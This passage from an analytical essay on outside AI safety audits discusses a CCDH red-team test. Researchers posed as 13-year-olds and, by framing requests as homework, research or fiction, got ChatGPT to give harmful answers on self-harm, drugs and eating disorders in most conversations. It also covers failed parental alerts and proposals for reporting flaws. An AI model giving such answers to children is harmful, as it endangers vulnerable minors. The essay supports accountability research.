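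Keeping the cases secret also prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. Nobody outside OpenAI could have told from GPT-5.5's score on hate that acceptable translation requests had lowered it.

As a reasonable compromise, a developer could let a few outside reviewers read a random sample of its cases under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how often they disagreed with its labels. If they checked 200 cases and disputed ten, readers would know that about 5% of the labels were in doubt, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The developer would not have to publish any jailbreaks. This wouldn't work for illegal images, which most outside reviewers couldn't legally view.

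### Simulated children and real ones

OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to realistic conversations than outside auditors. WildChat can partly make up for this when auditors study everyday failures, but it can't replace recent conversations with teenagers. Outside groups studying how ChatGPT responds to children therefore often pose as children.

In October 2026, CCDH researchers created four free ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. From each account they asked the same 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs and alcohol, and suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation each time. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the headline results, and Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting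 Bid* describes the method in more detail.

The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 conversations, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. ChatGPT gave a harmful answer in 49 of those 71, about 69%, which brought the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish child's account partway through this round, and the researchers counted the unfinished attempts as safe, so the final 82% might otherwise have been higher.

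The 41% is less precise than a sample of 120 suggests, because every account received the same questions. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 120 answers would give about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the margin would be about 14 points. Even the low end of that range, about 27%, is a poor result for accounts that OpenAI knew to be registered to 13-year-olds.

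CCDH's test does not estimate how often real teenagers receive harmful answers, because CCDH chose difficult subjects and its own staff decided what counted as harmful. Most teenagers' conversations are probably about other things. But a teenager already thinking about self-harm might well ask questions like these, and the test is much more relevant to that teenager than an average over everyone's conversations.

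According to Brinsa, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers don't apply this method consistently across AI products. That would be a good objection to a claim that ChatGPT is worse than its rivals, but it doesn't address the complaint that ChatGPT gave 49 harmful replies to accounts registered to children. OpenAI could respond to the complaint by explaining which of the 49 replies it considers acceptable, or by publishing failure rates for real teenagers' conversations on the same subjects.

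OpenAI's parental alerts, which are meant to tell parents when a teenager may be in danger, show how little an outsider can learn from a test account. The British parent received one alert and the Irish parent two, all about suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian parents received none. No parent was alerted about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first replies to those questions harmful. The researchers couldn't tell whether a human reviewer had read the American and Canadian conversations and decided against an alert, or whether the system had never flagged them.

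The age of the accounts may be part of the explanation. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, separately tested ChatGPT's teen protections and found that they weren't working as promised. Its testers received an alert about disordered eating, but alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. On new accounts, testers could discuss suicide or self-harm for up to an hour without triggering an alert.

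CCDH left its accounts alone for at least a day before testing, which is probably far too short to build up such a history. Its results may understate how well the alerts work for a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months, but they are still a fair warning to a family that has just set up an account. Outsiders could compare new and long-used accounts by using some for several weeks before the test, though this would make the study slower and more expensive. OpenAI could make the same comparison from its own records in an afternoon.

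### Reporting flaws to the people who can fix them

Outsiders who find a failure may also have trouble getting anyone to act on it. In its earlier test, CCDH posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and submitted 20 reports of harmful content through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. CCDH says 19 received no response. Somebody at OpenAI may have read them, but the person reporting could not tell. The testers had also turned off data sharing, so their conversations would not have qualified for OpenAI's replay studies.

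The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three changes that borrow from computer security, where researchers have long had agreed ways to report a software flaw before publishing it. The first is a standard report with details such as the system's version, when the flaw occurred and which policy it broke. A thumbs-down on a whole conversation supplies very little of this information.

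Longpre and colleagues also want developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to promise legal protection to people who look for them in good faith. The CCDH test suggests why this matters, because a safety system that correctly pauses an account when a child seems to be in danger also interrupts a researcher who is testing it. Under such a programme, the researcher could register the account in advance. The team that runs the safety system shouldn't know which account it is, or the test would not show how the system treats ordinary users.

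The remaining proposal is a shared way to send each report to every developer whose model is affected. More than half of the jailbreaks in *The Date You Didn't Set* also worked on a second model. Someone who reports such a jailbreak to only one company leaves users of other models exposed, and may not know which other models share the weakness. A coordinator could test the prompt on several models and privately notify the affected developers before anyone publishes it.

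Some of this already exists in limited form. Gray Swan's bounty covers several developers' models and has more than one sponsor, and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 includes a bug bounty for biological risks. Both reward skilled people for attacks on chosen subjects. The woman in the invented case has a few threatening messages, but no attack to submit and no transcript. She needs the company to find the conversation, stop the man and tell her what it has done.
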